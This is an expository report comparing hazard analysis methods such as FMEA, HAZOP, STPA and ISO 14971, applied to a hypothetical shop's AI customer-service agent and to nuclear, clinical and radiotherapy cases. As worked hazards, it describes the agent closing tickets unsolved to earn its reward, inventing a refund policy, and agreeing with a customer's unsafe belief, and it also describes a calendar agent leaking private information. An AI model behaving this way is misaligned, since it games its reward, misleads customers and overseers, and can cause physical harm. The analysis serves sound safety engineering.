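A loss scenario for the ticket closed too early starts with a customer complaining that a refund hasn't arrived. The agent replies with an explanation and asks if that solves the problem, but the customer takes a day to answer. The ticket software reports "no reply", which doesn't show whether the refund arrived. The agent closes the ticket and earns its reward. The managers see the number of closed tickets rise and think the service is improving, so they leave the reward unchanged. The shop could fix this by letting the agent check the payment system and by rewarding only tickets with a confirmed solution. The team might find the problem as early as the second step, because the diagram has an arrow reporting closed tickets to the managers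 but none reporting solved problems.

STPA identifies the invented refund policy at the third step, as long as the team has listed misinformed customers as a hazard. The fourth step helps the team work out how the agent could come to invent one. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to check, among other causes, whether a controller that receives no information assumes a default value. This should prompt the team to test what the agent says when it has no refund rule, which they can do in an afternoon.

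The heater case also appears at the third step, but only as an unsafe action, and its mechanism is harder to find. If the agent has the maker's warning, the case belongs to Thomas's class in which the controller has correct information but gives an unsafe command, and the analyst has to work out why. Thomas's simplest advice is to ask subject-matter experts. On one real project, they took less than 15 minutes to suggest causes.

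Experts on a brake computer can look up its written rules, but nobody wrote a rule for how a language model weighs a customer's belief against a printed warning. The team therefore depends on experience with such models, as it did in the HAZOP. Without that experience, it could still use Thomas's longer checklist, which includes conflicting inputs. The customer's message conflicts with the maker's warning, so a careful team might find the mechanism this way.

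### Naming an action without explaining it

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that the third step does not try to establish causes. The team can therefore write the constraint "the agent must not call a use safe when the maker warns against it" before anyone knows why the agent might violate it. The constraint applies whatever the cause, even one that researchers haven't discovered yet. This is STPA's main strength for emergent model behaviour, because engineers can try to block a harmful action without predicting the behaviour behind it.

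*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how such constraints might work for an agent that manages a calendar. In its example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and accidentally reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues. The paper proposes a rule that an email must not contain information that is private from its recipient. A program outside the agent would check each email before it was sent, so enforcement would not depend on the agent's cooperation.

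The shop could do the same with refunds and tickets. A program can reject a refund that matches no rule, or refuse to close a ticket while a payment is outstanding. The heater answer is harder to control because a simple program can't reliably tell whether a sentence calls a dangerous use safe. A second language model could check it, but Doshi and colleagues point out that such checks offer no guarantee. The constraint is therefore much easier to enforce on the agent's tool use than on what it tells customers.

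STPA also cannot predict which unsafe actions will occur, or how often. Leveson and Thomas leave likelihood out partly because they have seen projects dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely when there were reasonable ways for them to happen. But a team that has to decide which of eighty unsafe control actions to test first can then rank them only by the severity of the loss, not by how prone its model is to each one.

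Suppose the shop switches to a new model that agrees with mistaken customers ten times as often. The control structure and the list of unsafe control actions stay the same. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to AI tools for safety analysis, likewise finds hazards in the tool around the model rather than in any single model, such as a call to the model that nobody logs. An analysis like this stays useful when the model changes, but it can't show that the new model is worse.

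### What the team has to supply

If the shop lists only its own losses, early closing may not count as a problem, because the customer gives up and the shop keeps the money. Doshi and colleagues have analysts list everyone the system affects, directly or indirectly, and turn what each person values into a possible loss. For the heater, this could add the neighbours, who would share the risk of a fire, but only if somebody thinks of them.

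The system boundary matters just as much. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts the designers have some control over. If the shop asks its software team to do the analysis, the team may leave out the managers, and the table would then omit the unsafe reward.

The acetylene explosion in New Jersey shows the same problem. An STPA that covered only the generator and its valves would not have included the workers who opened the drain in the shed as controllers. If the team had included them, "opens the drain when gas can reach it" would have been an ordinary answer to the second question. The team wouldn't have needed to notice the heater, because STPA assumes worst-case conditions, which for a shed full of acetylene include something to ignite it. This helps because, according to Leveson and Thomas, a control structure doesn't usually show which objects are physically close to each other.

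STPA also requires the team to list the commands that a controller can give. A brake computer has only a few, but an agent that can run its own code may act in ways that the team's control diagram doesn't include. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a narrow task because it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. STPA therefore helps least with agents that can act in the widest range of unexpected ways.

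### How far two analysts agree

The four questions make the third step systematic because each command has four cells in the table, and a reviewer can see if one is empty. But a controller missing from the control diagram has no cells, so its absence is as hard to notice as a missing row in an FMEA.

Leveson and Thomas argue that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. If the team mislabels a command as feedback, it will miss the resulting scenario in the third step but should find it in the fourth, which examines missing and delayed feedback. This argument holds for an arrow that is mislabelled in the control structure diagram, but not for one that is missing. By contrast, *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) says that analysts' perspectives affect how they draw the control structure, which in turn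 significantly affects the outcome.

The shop's diagram could easily vary in this way. One analyst might draw the agent's answers as commands to the customer. Another might decide that a chatbot doesn't control customers, draw the answers as information, and never apply the four questions to them. The second analyst could still find the heater harm by treating the customer as the controller of the heater and the agent's answer as wrong information. An analyst who left the customer's home outside the boundary would probably miss the harm.

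In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) measured how consistent each analyst's results were when they repeated an analysis, and how accurately analysts predicted risks. STPA identified the most risks of the three methods tested, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme and Stanton, studied agreement between different people, which is closer to the problem of the two diagrams, with 30 expert analysts and a STAMP-based method for investigating past accidents. Agreement was again weak to moderate, although significantly better than with two rival methods. These analysts knew what had gone wrong, so people using STPA to look for future accidents may well agree less.

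Thomas's work also suggests that the method leaves a lot to the analyst. In his 2013 thesis, he called the use of STPA up to then "ad-hoc", and in his 2025 slides he quotes the complaint that the fourth step still "feels ad-hoc". He lists fourteen applications of a more formal procedure for that step, from nuclear power to software at Google, and reports that in each one it found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. Thomas helped develop the procedure, so this is not an independent test. The procedure also starts from the unsafe control actions, so it won't reveal a controller missing from the diagram. To catch that, the shop could have two people draw the control structure separately and compare their drawings before either starts on the four questions.

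## Reasonably foreseeable misuse in ISO 14971 and in AI law

People often use products in ways the maker never intended. ISO 14971 requires medical device manufacturers to consider some of these uses, known as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", before they sell a device. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule and uses the same phrase.

### What the definition covers

ISO defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The manufacturer's specifications, instructions and other information define the intended use. Users may be professionals or members of the public, and may misuse the product by accident or on purpose.

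The Johner Institute, which advises medical device makers, gives the example of a patient who shares a lancet (a small blade for drawing a drop of blood) with the rest of the family. The instructions say to use each lancet only once, but manufacturers can easily predict that some families will ignore them.

The phrase "readily predictable" is hard to apply because ISO sets no threshold. The Johner Institute admits there is no clear line and suggests treating an action as foreseeable if it has happened once. Its example of unforeseeable misuse is using a disposable scalpel, made for general surgery, in experimental microsurgery on the nervous system, though by the institute's own rule this would become foreseeable once one surgeon had tried it.

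The rule would work badly for a chatbot. A million users might try thousands of odd things in the first week, and all of them would then count as foreseeable. When the team writes its list before release, the rule would help only with things people had already done with similar products. ISO expects more, and advises manufacturers to try "to look into the future" for hazards from potential uses.

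### From hazard to harm

Clause 5.2 of ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to document the device's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under clause 5.4, the manufacturer uses this documentation, along with the features that affect the device's safety, to identify known and foreseeable hazards. For each hazard, it considers which sequences or combinations of events could lead to a hazardous situation, and what harm could follow.

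For the shared lancet, the hazard is a virus in the first person's blood. In the sequence of events, one person uses the lancet and then a relative picks it up. The hazardous situation is the contaminated blade breaking the relative's skin, and the harm is an infection.

The manufacturer can estimate the probability of harm in two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm:

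P = P1 × P2

*Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* applies the distinction between a hazardous situation and harm to cancer screening. If a program misses a tumour, the patient is in a hazardous situation but has not necessarily been harmed, because harm depends on how the disease develops.

Suppose the online shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that a dangerous use is safe in one out of 1,000 conversations about heaters, and one out of 200 customers who get this answer then has a fire. The probability of a fire is 0.001 × 0.005, or five fires per million conversations. If a new model makes the mistake ten times as often, P1 and the overall risk both rise tenfold. An STPA would not show this change. But the shop can make this calculation only if it has measured how often the agent makes the mistake.

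ISO recommends building the list first from experience of similar devices, including accident reports, and then from tables of typical hazards such as radiation, toxic substances and incorrect measurements. A team can also start from a possible harm and work backwards, but ISO warns that this is not a thorough analysis and that the team will find many sequences of events only by using systematic techniques.

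### Misuse, use error and abnormal use

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote a separate standard, IEC 62366-1, on making medical devices safe to use. It defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result than the manufacturer intended or the user expected. For example, a nurse might enter a laboratory blood glucose value in mmol/l into a device that uses mg/dl, which would make the number too low by a factor of about 18.

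Abnormal use is a deliberate violation of normal use that the manufacturer can't reasonably do more to prevent through the user interface. The Johner Institute gives the example of a hospital technician who disables a respirator's safety alarms to keep them from going off needlessly.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse includes use errors and any abnormal use that people could readily predict. A manufacturer may therefore have to consider the technician and the disabled alarms under ISO 14971, even though the usability standard doesn't require it to assess the risk.

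The definition of abnormal use also creates a loophole. If a company decides that no better interface could stop people from disabling the alarms, it can leave the problem out of its usability work, but the standard notes that it must still consider other kinds of control. Medtec China's *Why human factors terminology needs updating* points out that the US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance used a narrower definition, which covered only abuse and sabotage. Under that definition, fewer deliberate acts fell outside the usability work.

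Calling something a use error doesn't mean the user is to blame. In a 2020 amendment, ISO and the IEC note that use errors often indicate flaws in the user interface.

### When the behaviour comes from the model

Misuse is something people do. The usability standard defines a user as a person, and it does not count a malfunction that causes an unexpected result as a use error. No one has misused the shop's agent if it invents a policy when a customer asks about refunds.

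The invented policy could still be a hazard under clause 5.4, which covers normal use as well as misuse. In one of ISO's examples, a patient charged with static electricity touches an infusion pump, and the discharge disables both the pump and its alarm. The manufacturer has to consider this hazard even though the patient did nothing wrong. To list such hazards, the manufacturer has to know what static electricity does to electronics, and the shop's team has to know that language models invent rules, which neither will learn by thinking about misuse.

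ISO's definition of harm is another obstacle for the shop, because it may not cover a customer who relies on a false refund policy and loses only money.

The misuse rule is more useful in the heater case. Leaving a heater on under a blanket is foreseeable misuse of the heater, but asking about it is ordinary use of an agent that answers questions about products. Asking questions that assume the desired answer is also readily predictable customer behaviour. A team can write this down without knowing anything about language models, then test the agent with questions from customers who are confident and wrong instead of neutral questions. These tests could show that the agent gives way to false beliefs, so predicting what people will do can help a team discover an emergent model behaviour that it could not have predicted.

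The rule can mislead the team about the tickets. A customer who loses a refund because they took a day to reply has arguably made a use error by failing to act. If the team stops there, it will send customers reminders and leave the reward unchanged. The managers' decision to set the reward is also human behavior, but the shop is unlikely to call its own policy misuse. The language model's supplier might call it misuse, because it can treat the shop as a professional user and predict that some shops will reward closed tickets.

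### What a general-purpose model is for

ISO expects a description of intended use to include details such as the patients, the users, the surroundings and how the device works. A company that sells a language model for writing, programming and answering questions can't say much about any of these. With such a broad purpose, almost every use is intended, so the company has to look for hazards in all of them. If it declares a narrow purpose, many real uses become misuse, and it only has to consider misuse that is readily predictable. The company could therefore shorten its list of hazards by rewording the purpose, without making the model any safer.

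The shop can define a purpose for its own agent more easily than the supplier can for the model. Under ISO's definitions, someone who changes a device's intended use and offers it under their own name, without acting for the original manufacturer, should count as the manufacturer of the modified device. By analogy, the shop would be responsible for analysing its agent. Even if the shop says the agent is only for questions about products and orders, customers will predictably ask it other things, such as whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, so the shop should list those questions as foreseeable misuse.

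### Guidance for machine learning

*Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), from the British Standards Institution (BSI) and an American association for medical instrumentation (AAMI), explains how to follow ISO 14971 for devices that learn from data, without changing the process itself. BSI and AAMI point out that manufacturers are more likely to miss hazards when they lack experience with similar AI devices.

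One example is a program trained to distinguish wolves from husky dogs. Many of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the program learned to identify wolves by the snow. Developers who know about this case can check whether a medical program relies on some irrelevant detail of a scan, but they still have to work out which detail it might be.

ISO (2026) published its own guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June 2026. According to ISO's page for the published edition, the guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review of the published text, reports the same exclusion in clause 1, and BSI repeats it for the British edition. The exclusion applies only to the guidance, so the maker of a medical device with a language model can still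 use the ISO 14971 process, but without ISO's advice on the hazards of machine learning.

NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky" because language models fit the document's definition of machine learning. For example, it is unclear how the exclusion applies when a manufacturer uses a language model only to sort scans into two categories. NSF also notes that the guidance assumes models with a limited range of outputs and a correct answer to test against. Many of the questions put to the shop's agent have correct answers, but its range of outputs is not limited.

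Some of the guidance would still help the shop. The published document includes fifteen rows of example hazards, among them people trusting a model too much. In the final draft, ISO emphasised that foreseeable misuse includes use errors caused by a lack of transparency. It also accepted that unforeseen failures can always occur, even if developers follow best practice. It told manufacturers to consider cases where a device fails "silently", without warning the user. The heater answer fails this way because the customer gets a fluent reply and has no reason to doubt it.

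### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a wider definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 3 covers use outside an AI system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour "or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". The misuse therefore doesn't have to come directly from a person. A customer's AI assistant might send the shop's agent the same refund request in fifty different wordings until one works. But the definition doesn't cover an agent that invents a policy in response to an ordinary question.

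Under Article 3, advertising also helps determine what a system is for. If the shop's website invites customers to ask the agent anything about their heater, the shop would struggle to argue that safety questions were misuse.

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must then estimate the risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The article mentions misuse only in this second step, but a provider can't estimate a risk it hasn't identified. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment and credit scoring, and some AI in medical devices, but would not normally include a customer-service agent.

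Companies that supply general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", its provider must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its signatories agree to list possible systemic risks and write scenarios for how the harms could come about. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

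The code goes further than ISO's misuse rule because it treats a model's own tendencies as a source of risk. It also commits signatories to open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, which they don't have to name in advance. But this testing covers only systemic risks, and a model inventing a refund policy for a shop is far too minor to count as one.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Under the Act's original timetable, Article 9 would apply from that same date to systems such as those used in recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. As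 of December 2026, Article 9 does not yet bind makers of AI medical devices under either timetable, and whether it binds makers of recruitment systems depends on whether the postponement was adopted.

### What a court would have expected

Courts consider foreseeability after somebody has suffered harm. In a negligence case, the court decides what a reasonable maker should have expected. A company can't defend itself just by showing that its team never thought of the harm.

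British courts have also had to decide how much of an accident a defendant must be able to foresee. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left a manhole in Edinburgh open under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell into the hole while two boys were playing there, causing an explosion that badly burned one of them. The judges accepted that the explosion was unforeseeable but still held the post office liable, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

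In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the Privy Council did not hold a ship's charterers liable for a fire that damaged a wharf in Sydney. The charterers had spilled oil into the harbour but could not reasonably have known that it would burn on water.

In these cases, it mattered whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have foreseen the exact mechanism. A customer burned after following the agent's advice could argue that wrong safety advice foreseeably causes burns. It might not help the shop to reply that it didn't know language models give way to mistaken customers. Engineers need to know more than a court does, because they use the mechanism to work out what to test and change.

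The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must show that the product was defective, but they don't have to prove negligence. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the effects of any ability to keep learning after sale. A maker can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has opted out of this defence. This is much harder than proving that a behaviour was not "readily predictable". The defence may fail if one laboratory has already published a report of the behaviour, even if the maker's team had never heard of it.

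### The four approaches compared

*Open ventilator evaluation framework* notes that ISO 14971 does not prescribe particular tools for assessing risk. A manufacturer can therefore use FMEA, HAZOP or STPA within the ISO process. The last row of the table shows what the shop's team might find using only the standard's prompts.

| Method | Where the search starts | What prompts it | Invented refund policy | Agreement with a false belief | Tickets closed unsolved |
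|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Parts or functions | Seven ways to fail | Found if the team knows that models invent rules | Finds the wrong answer, but probably not the cause | Finds early closing, but probably not the reward |
| HAZOP | Design intentions | Guide words | Found if the team knows that models invent rules | REVERSE finds the answer; the cause takes experience | Found if the intention is to solve the problem |
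| STPA | Losses and the control structure | Four questions about each command | Found if misinformed customers are a listed hazard | Finds the unsafe answer; the cause is harder | Finds the reward if the diagram includes managers |
| ISO 14971 | Intended use, foreseeable misuse and safety features | Past experience and lists of typical hazards | Found from similar incidents if lost money counts as harm | Predicts the customer's part, which testing can build on | Finds slow replies, but probably not the reward |

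## Comparisons of the methods on the same system

The hazard analyses of the online shop's agent started with three harms that somebody had already chosen. A harder test is to give one real system to two methods, or to two teams, and compare their lists. Researchers have done this with nuclear plant controls, a spacecraft, a car's collision avoidance system and several clinics. The lists often differ considerably, but it is hard to tell whether the method or the analyst caused the differences.

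### Six methods on two nuclear plant controls

Engineers at US nuclear plants told the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, that new digital controls sometimes shut down a plant in ways their FMEAs had missed. EPRI responded by trying six methods on two control systems, each taken from a real event. The methods were an FMEA that starts from parts, an FMEA that starts from functions, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and purpose graph analysis, which comes from defence projects. In September 2013, EPRI's researchers described the work to a committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The transcript is the commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

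The first system controls an emergency pump that forces water into the reactor. A steam turbine drives the pump. In the real event, operators pressed the start button two or three times during a routine test, and each time the system shut itself down.

A leaking steam valve had already set the turbine turning at about 700 revolutions a minute. To protect the turbine, the control software would cut off the steam if the speed reached 1,000 before the software received a signal to start. That signal came only once the steam admission valve was 17% open. A turbine starting from rest could not reach 1,000 by then, but one already turning at 700 could. The operators' display showed water flow but not the turbine's speed, so they could not see what was wrong.

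EPRI gave a block diagram of the system to two STPA analysts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), John Thomas and Blandine Antoine, without telling them about the event. Three days later they sent back a list of things that could make the system misbehave, which included the actual cause, a start signal that arrived too late.

The second system controls the pumps that send cooling water to a plant's condenser. The plant needs four pumps to run at full power. Technicians were removing a failed communication module when they dropped a screw into the rack. The screw short-circuited the backplane, the board that the modules plug into, and disabled a second module. Half of the control system lost contact with the other half. Valves that close when they receive no signal then closed, two pumps stopped and the plant shut down.

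EPRI's parts FMEA missed this. The analysts considered one failure at a time and assumed that the standby would take over if the main controller failed. They also left out a failed backplane, although some of them had been writing FMEAs for thirty years. Bruce Geddes, one of EPRI's investigators, said that they could and should have included it.

The fault tree did better because it includes combinations of failures. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) gives the example of two pumps, either of which can supply enough water. If each pump can fail in four ways, 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of failures will cut off the supply. EPRI's fault tree showed that losing certain pairs of control parts, such as the two communication modules, could stop enough pumps to shut down the plant. This surprised EPRI's analysts because the system had so much redundancy.

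A HAZOP then found a single cause that could disable both modules. The team considered what would happen if a module had no signal, and worked back to a failed backplane. The team may have succeeded partly because it already had the fault tree's result and knew that it was looking for a reported event. It also had help from a trained facilitator, who had to take the members through the method at least twice.

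### Whether STPA alone found the pump fault

STPA's proponents make a stronger claim about the emergency pump. According to Teikari, the *STPA Primer* states that STPA was the only method in EPRI's comparison to find the scenario behind a real accident unknown to the analysts. The STPA slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* call the comparison a "blind study to test multiple methods".

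EPRI's own account supports only part of this. Geddes told the committee that neither a parts FMEA nor a fault tree would show how the pump came to shut itself down. He did not say how well HAZOP or purpose graph analysis had done on the pump. He described only the STPA analysts as working blind. EPRI had chosen both events from records it had already studied.

The fault tree for the pump also did not cover the software. Its analysts stopped at the governor valve, which controls the turbine's steam, and marked it as the point where another method should take over. The functional FMEA likewise flagged the flow control system for closer study and went no further. Neither analysis had much chance of finding a conflict between two rules in the software.

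The scoring favoured STPA as well. Geddes knew the answer and stopped the analysts when he saw it on their list. A team that lists more causes is more likely to include the one the examiner has in mind, but nobody told the committee how many other causes were on the list, or how many of those could really happen.

John Stetkar, a member of the committee, doubted that the method deserved the credit. He said designers of emergency diesel generators had been bypassing this kind of protective shutdown for fifty years because they did not want it to stop an engine the plant needed. At least somebody who had worked on diesels could therefore have foreseen the mechanism of the fault. Stetkar also warned that the pump was a simple system, and that a person still has to judge every combination in an STPA table. Thomas agreed that the result depends on the person, but argued that STPA gives an experienced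 engineer more guidance than a fault tree does.

Two people with a block diagram found in three days a fault that the plant's engineers discovered only after the event. That is still impressive, but the evidence does not show that only STPA could have found it. EPRI doubted that any single method would be both complete and affordable. It suggested using fault trees or a functional FMEA to identify the plant's dangerous behaviours, then STPA to look for their causes in the digital controls. Its advisers wanted more demonstrations before they were convinced.

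### How to measure overlap

EPRI's researchers checked whether each method found one known fault. Comparing whole lists is harder, because somebody has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. If two teams list *a* and *b* hazards and share *s* of them, they have listed *a* + *b* − *s* different hazards between them, and the overlap is

overlap = *s* / (*a* + *b* − *s*)

The FMEA of the shop's agent had four failure modes, and the STPA had four unsafe control actions. Both included the invented refund policy, the wrong safety answer and the ticket closed too early. Only the FMEA included the refund paid twice, and only the STPA included the managers' reward. The two analyses therefore shared three of five distinct items, or 60%.

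Suppose two entries match only if they also give the same cause. For the wrong safety answer, the FMEA team blamed missing instructions, while a careful STPA team might blame the customer's false belief. For early closing, the FMEA team blamed slow customers and the STPA team blamed the reward. Only the invented policy still matches, so the overlap falls to 1 / (4 + 4 − 1), or about 14%, although neither list has changed. An overlap figure means little unless the researchers explain how they matched the entries.

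### Two workshops at a clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts and colleagues compared two methods at a community clinic for patients taking drugs that prevent blood clots. Experienced leaders ran two consecutive workshops there on the same day with pharmacists, administrative staff and software developers. One used a version of FMEA adapted for health care, and the other used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a team works through broad prompts about what could go wrong instead of examining every step.

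The FMEA workshop listed 72 risks and the SWIFT workshop listed 61. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. The workshops therefore shared at most 30 risks, and together they listed at least 103 distinct risks. By the formula above, the overlap was at most about 29%.

If the clinic had held only the longer workshop, it would have missed at least 31 risks that the other one raised. Potts and colleagues judged that both methods had found important hazards, and concluded that a clinic should not rely on either alone. They also found that how a team defined the scope of the problem considerably influenced its list. Some of the difference between the lists may therefore come from each workshop's scope rather than its prompts. Without a second FMEA workshop, it is not possible to tell how much two lists made with the same method would have differed.

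### Why the longer list need not be the better one

Pawlicki and colleagues (2016) applied FMEA and STPA to stereotactic radiosurgery, which aims narrow beams of radiation at a small target such as a brain tumour. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while the STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios.

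Which method looks more thorough depends on which STPA results are compared with failure modes. STPA has the shorter list if unsafe control actions are counted, and the much longer one if scenarios are. Neither is an exact equivalent of a failure mode, because scenarios explain causes, and each unsafe control action here had between five and six scenarios on average. Hindmarsh and colleagues do not report how many hazards the two lists shared, which would be more informative than the totals.

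The totals also vary widely within one method. In the same review, FMEAs of radiosurgery list from 99 to 409 failure modes. The clinics had different equipment and procedures, but some of that range probably reflects how finely each team divided the process. A team can double its count by splitting "wrong dose" into "dose too high" and "dose too low" without thinking of anything new.

A long list is also harder to use. Eight of the 132 failure modes had a risk priority number above 300, so the clinic could start with those. STPA does not rank its scenarios, so a clinic with 472 of them needs another way to choose which to address first.

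Some entries may describe things that cannot happen. The STPA table for the emergency pump included a turbine that was too slow while the flow of water was too high. Geddes thought this was impossible, but Thomas wanted to keep it because valves leak and equipment breaks in ways that engineers do not normally consider. Thomas had a good reason, since the real event began with a leaking valve and a turbine that nobody knew was turning. But a comparison that only counts entries counts an impossible combination the same as a real danger.

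### FMEA and fault trees against STPA

The *STPA Primer* claims that the causes found with STPA are "a superset of those identified by other techniques". If so, an STPA should include every cause in an FMEA or a fault tree for the same system, and more.

The best support comes from a study of a Japanese spacecraft that carried cargo to the International Space Station. Teikari describes how Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues (2011) applied STPA to the spacecraft and compared the results with the space agency's existing fault trees. The STPA included every cause in the fault trees and added others, such as delayed commands and a controller with a wrong picture of the spacecraft's state. However, Leveson invented STPA. The fault trees also came first, and it is easier to include every cause on a list when the list is already available.

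A study from outside Leveson's group had a more modest result. In a master's thesis at McMaster University in Canada, Song (2012) applied STPA to a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant that engineers had already analysed with FMEA. Teikari reports that Song found more hazards, failure modes and causes than the engineers had, but that none of the additions was particularly significant.

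Sulaman and colleagues found even less difference in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019). They did an FMEA of a car's forward collision avoidance system, compared it with an STPA of the same system from an earlier study, and concluded that the two methods gave similar results. Sulaman had also worked on the earlier study, so the FMEA may have benefited from what the STPA had revealed. This could make the methods look more alike than they would if separate teams had applied them.

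In all these studies, the analysts differed in what they knew or in which method they knew best. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reduced this problem by giving 21 bachelor's and master's students the same training and tasks. The students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The experiment measured how well they identified safety requirements for the software, not how many hazards they found.

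The students covered more distinct requirements with STPA. The three methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand or use, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner concluded that STPA takes beginners more time. Both have also developed STPA software, so they had an interest in the outcome.

The result may not apply to experts. An FMEA team has to know how things fail, and students have had little chance to learn this. STPA's four questions and its list of possible control flaws give them some of that knowledge. An engineer with thirty years' experience might gain less from these prompts, although EPRI's missing backplane shows that experienced engineers need some prompting too.

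In 2014, Teikari found few applications of STPA that did not involve Leveson or her students. The studies by Song and by Sulaman and colleagues suggest that STPA's advantage is smaller when other people make the comparison, but there are too few such studies to be sure. None of them shows that STPA always finds everything the other methods do.

### Two teams using the same method

Differences between methods are hard to interpret without knowing how much two teams using the same method would differ. If two HAZOP teams shared only a third of their hazards, then a one-third overlap between a HAZOP and an FMEA would not be evidence that the methods find different hazards.

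For his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Jouko Suokas had analysts separately study the same system using either HAZOP or work safety analysis, a method for finding dangers in people's tasks. He also compared the hazards each method found with those found by other methods and with accident records.

The HAZOP and work safety analyses produced much useful information for preventing accidents, but they missed some contributors to accidents. Suokas attributed many of the omissions to how both methods search. They work more like rules of thumb than algorithms, suggesting where to look and leaving the analysts to work out the rest. Two teams can apply the same guide word to the same pipe and think of different causes.

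Newer methods have not removed the problem, since Hulme, Stanton and colleagues found only weak to moderate reliability for STPA.

Teams that agree on the list of hazards may also disagree about which ones matter most. Hindmarsh and colleagues include a radiosurgery study by Rah and colleagues (2016), who scored the 167 failure modes of one process in two ways. They counted 17 failure modes as high-risk using risk priority numbers and 14 using a matrix of risk levels. A clinic that can fund safeguards only for high-risk failure modes could end up with different safeguards depending on the scoring method.

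Some disagreements between teams have no practical consequences. Suokas judged the importance of the differences partly by the number of safety measures each analysis led to, and by the accidents and days of absence involved. Two teams studying the shop's agent might disagree about why it calls a dangerous use safe, but if both attach the maker's printed warning to its answers, the customer gets the same protection. The disagreement would matter if one team instead gave the agent a copy of the instructions and considered the problem solved, because the agent could still defer to a customer who believes the use is safe.

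## Hazard analyses checked against the incidents that followed

Two teams can miss the same hazards, so comparing their lists can't show how much of the real danger either team has found. For a stronger test, researchers collect incident reports from the workplace covered by a finished analysis and count how many of the incidents were of a type the analysis had listed. Most of this evidence comes from hospitals, which both do FMEAs and keep databases of errors and near misses.

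Ideally, the team would finish its list before any of the incidents happened. Only one of the four hospital studies below clearly followed that order. The others took their reports from services already running, so team members may have remembered some of the incidents while writing the list.

### Two antibiotics

In 2009, teams at two teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust each did an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the results with the trust's incident database for January 2006 to January 2009. They found 52 reports about the two drugs and kept 22, after excluding reports about patient groups that the FMEAs did not cover, such as children and dialysis patients.

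Thirteen of the 22 incidents (59%) were of types that the teams had listed. Neither team had listed omitted doses, which made up seven of the other nine incidents and were the most common type in the database. The remaining two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

The teams' frequency estimates did not match the reports either. They expected most of the failures on their lists to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams expected one of these failures to happen every three or four days, but staff had rated the matching incident "rare".

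### Three radiotherapy clinics

Radiotherapy staff scan the patient, outline the tumour and nearby organs on the scan, plan the dose on a computer, and then deliver it, usually over many sessions.

*Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) examines the planning of stereotactic body radiotherapy, which aims a few high doses at a small target. A group of doctors, physicists, planners and IT staff listed 63 failure modes. The department's reporting system had recorded 33 near misses related to this work in two and a half years. The list covered 20 of them (61%) and missed 13.

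Yang and colleagues calculate that the team missed 17%, dividing the 13 missed events by the 76 failure modes from both sources combined. But nobody had ever reported 43 of those failure modes. A team could lower this percentage by listing more failures that never happen, so 13 out of the 33 reported failure modes (39%) is a better measure of what the team missed.

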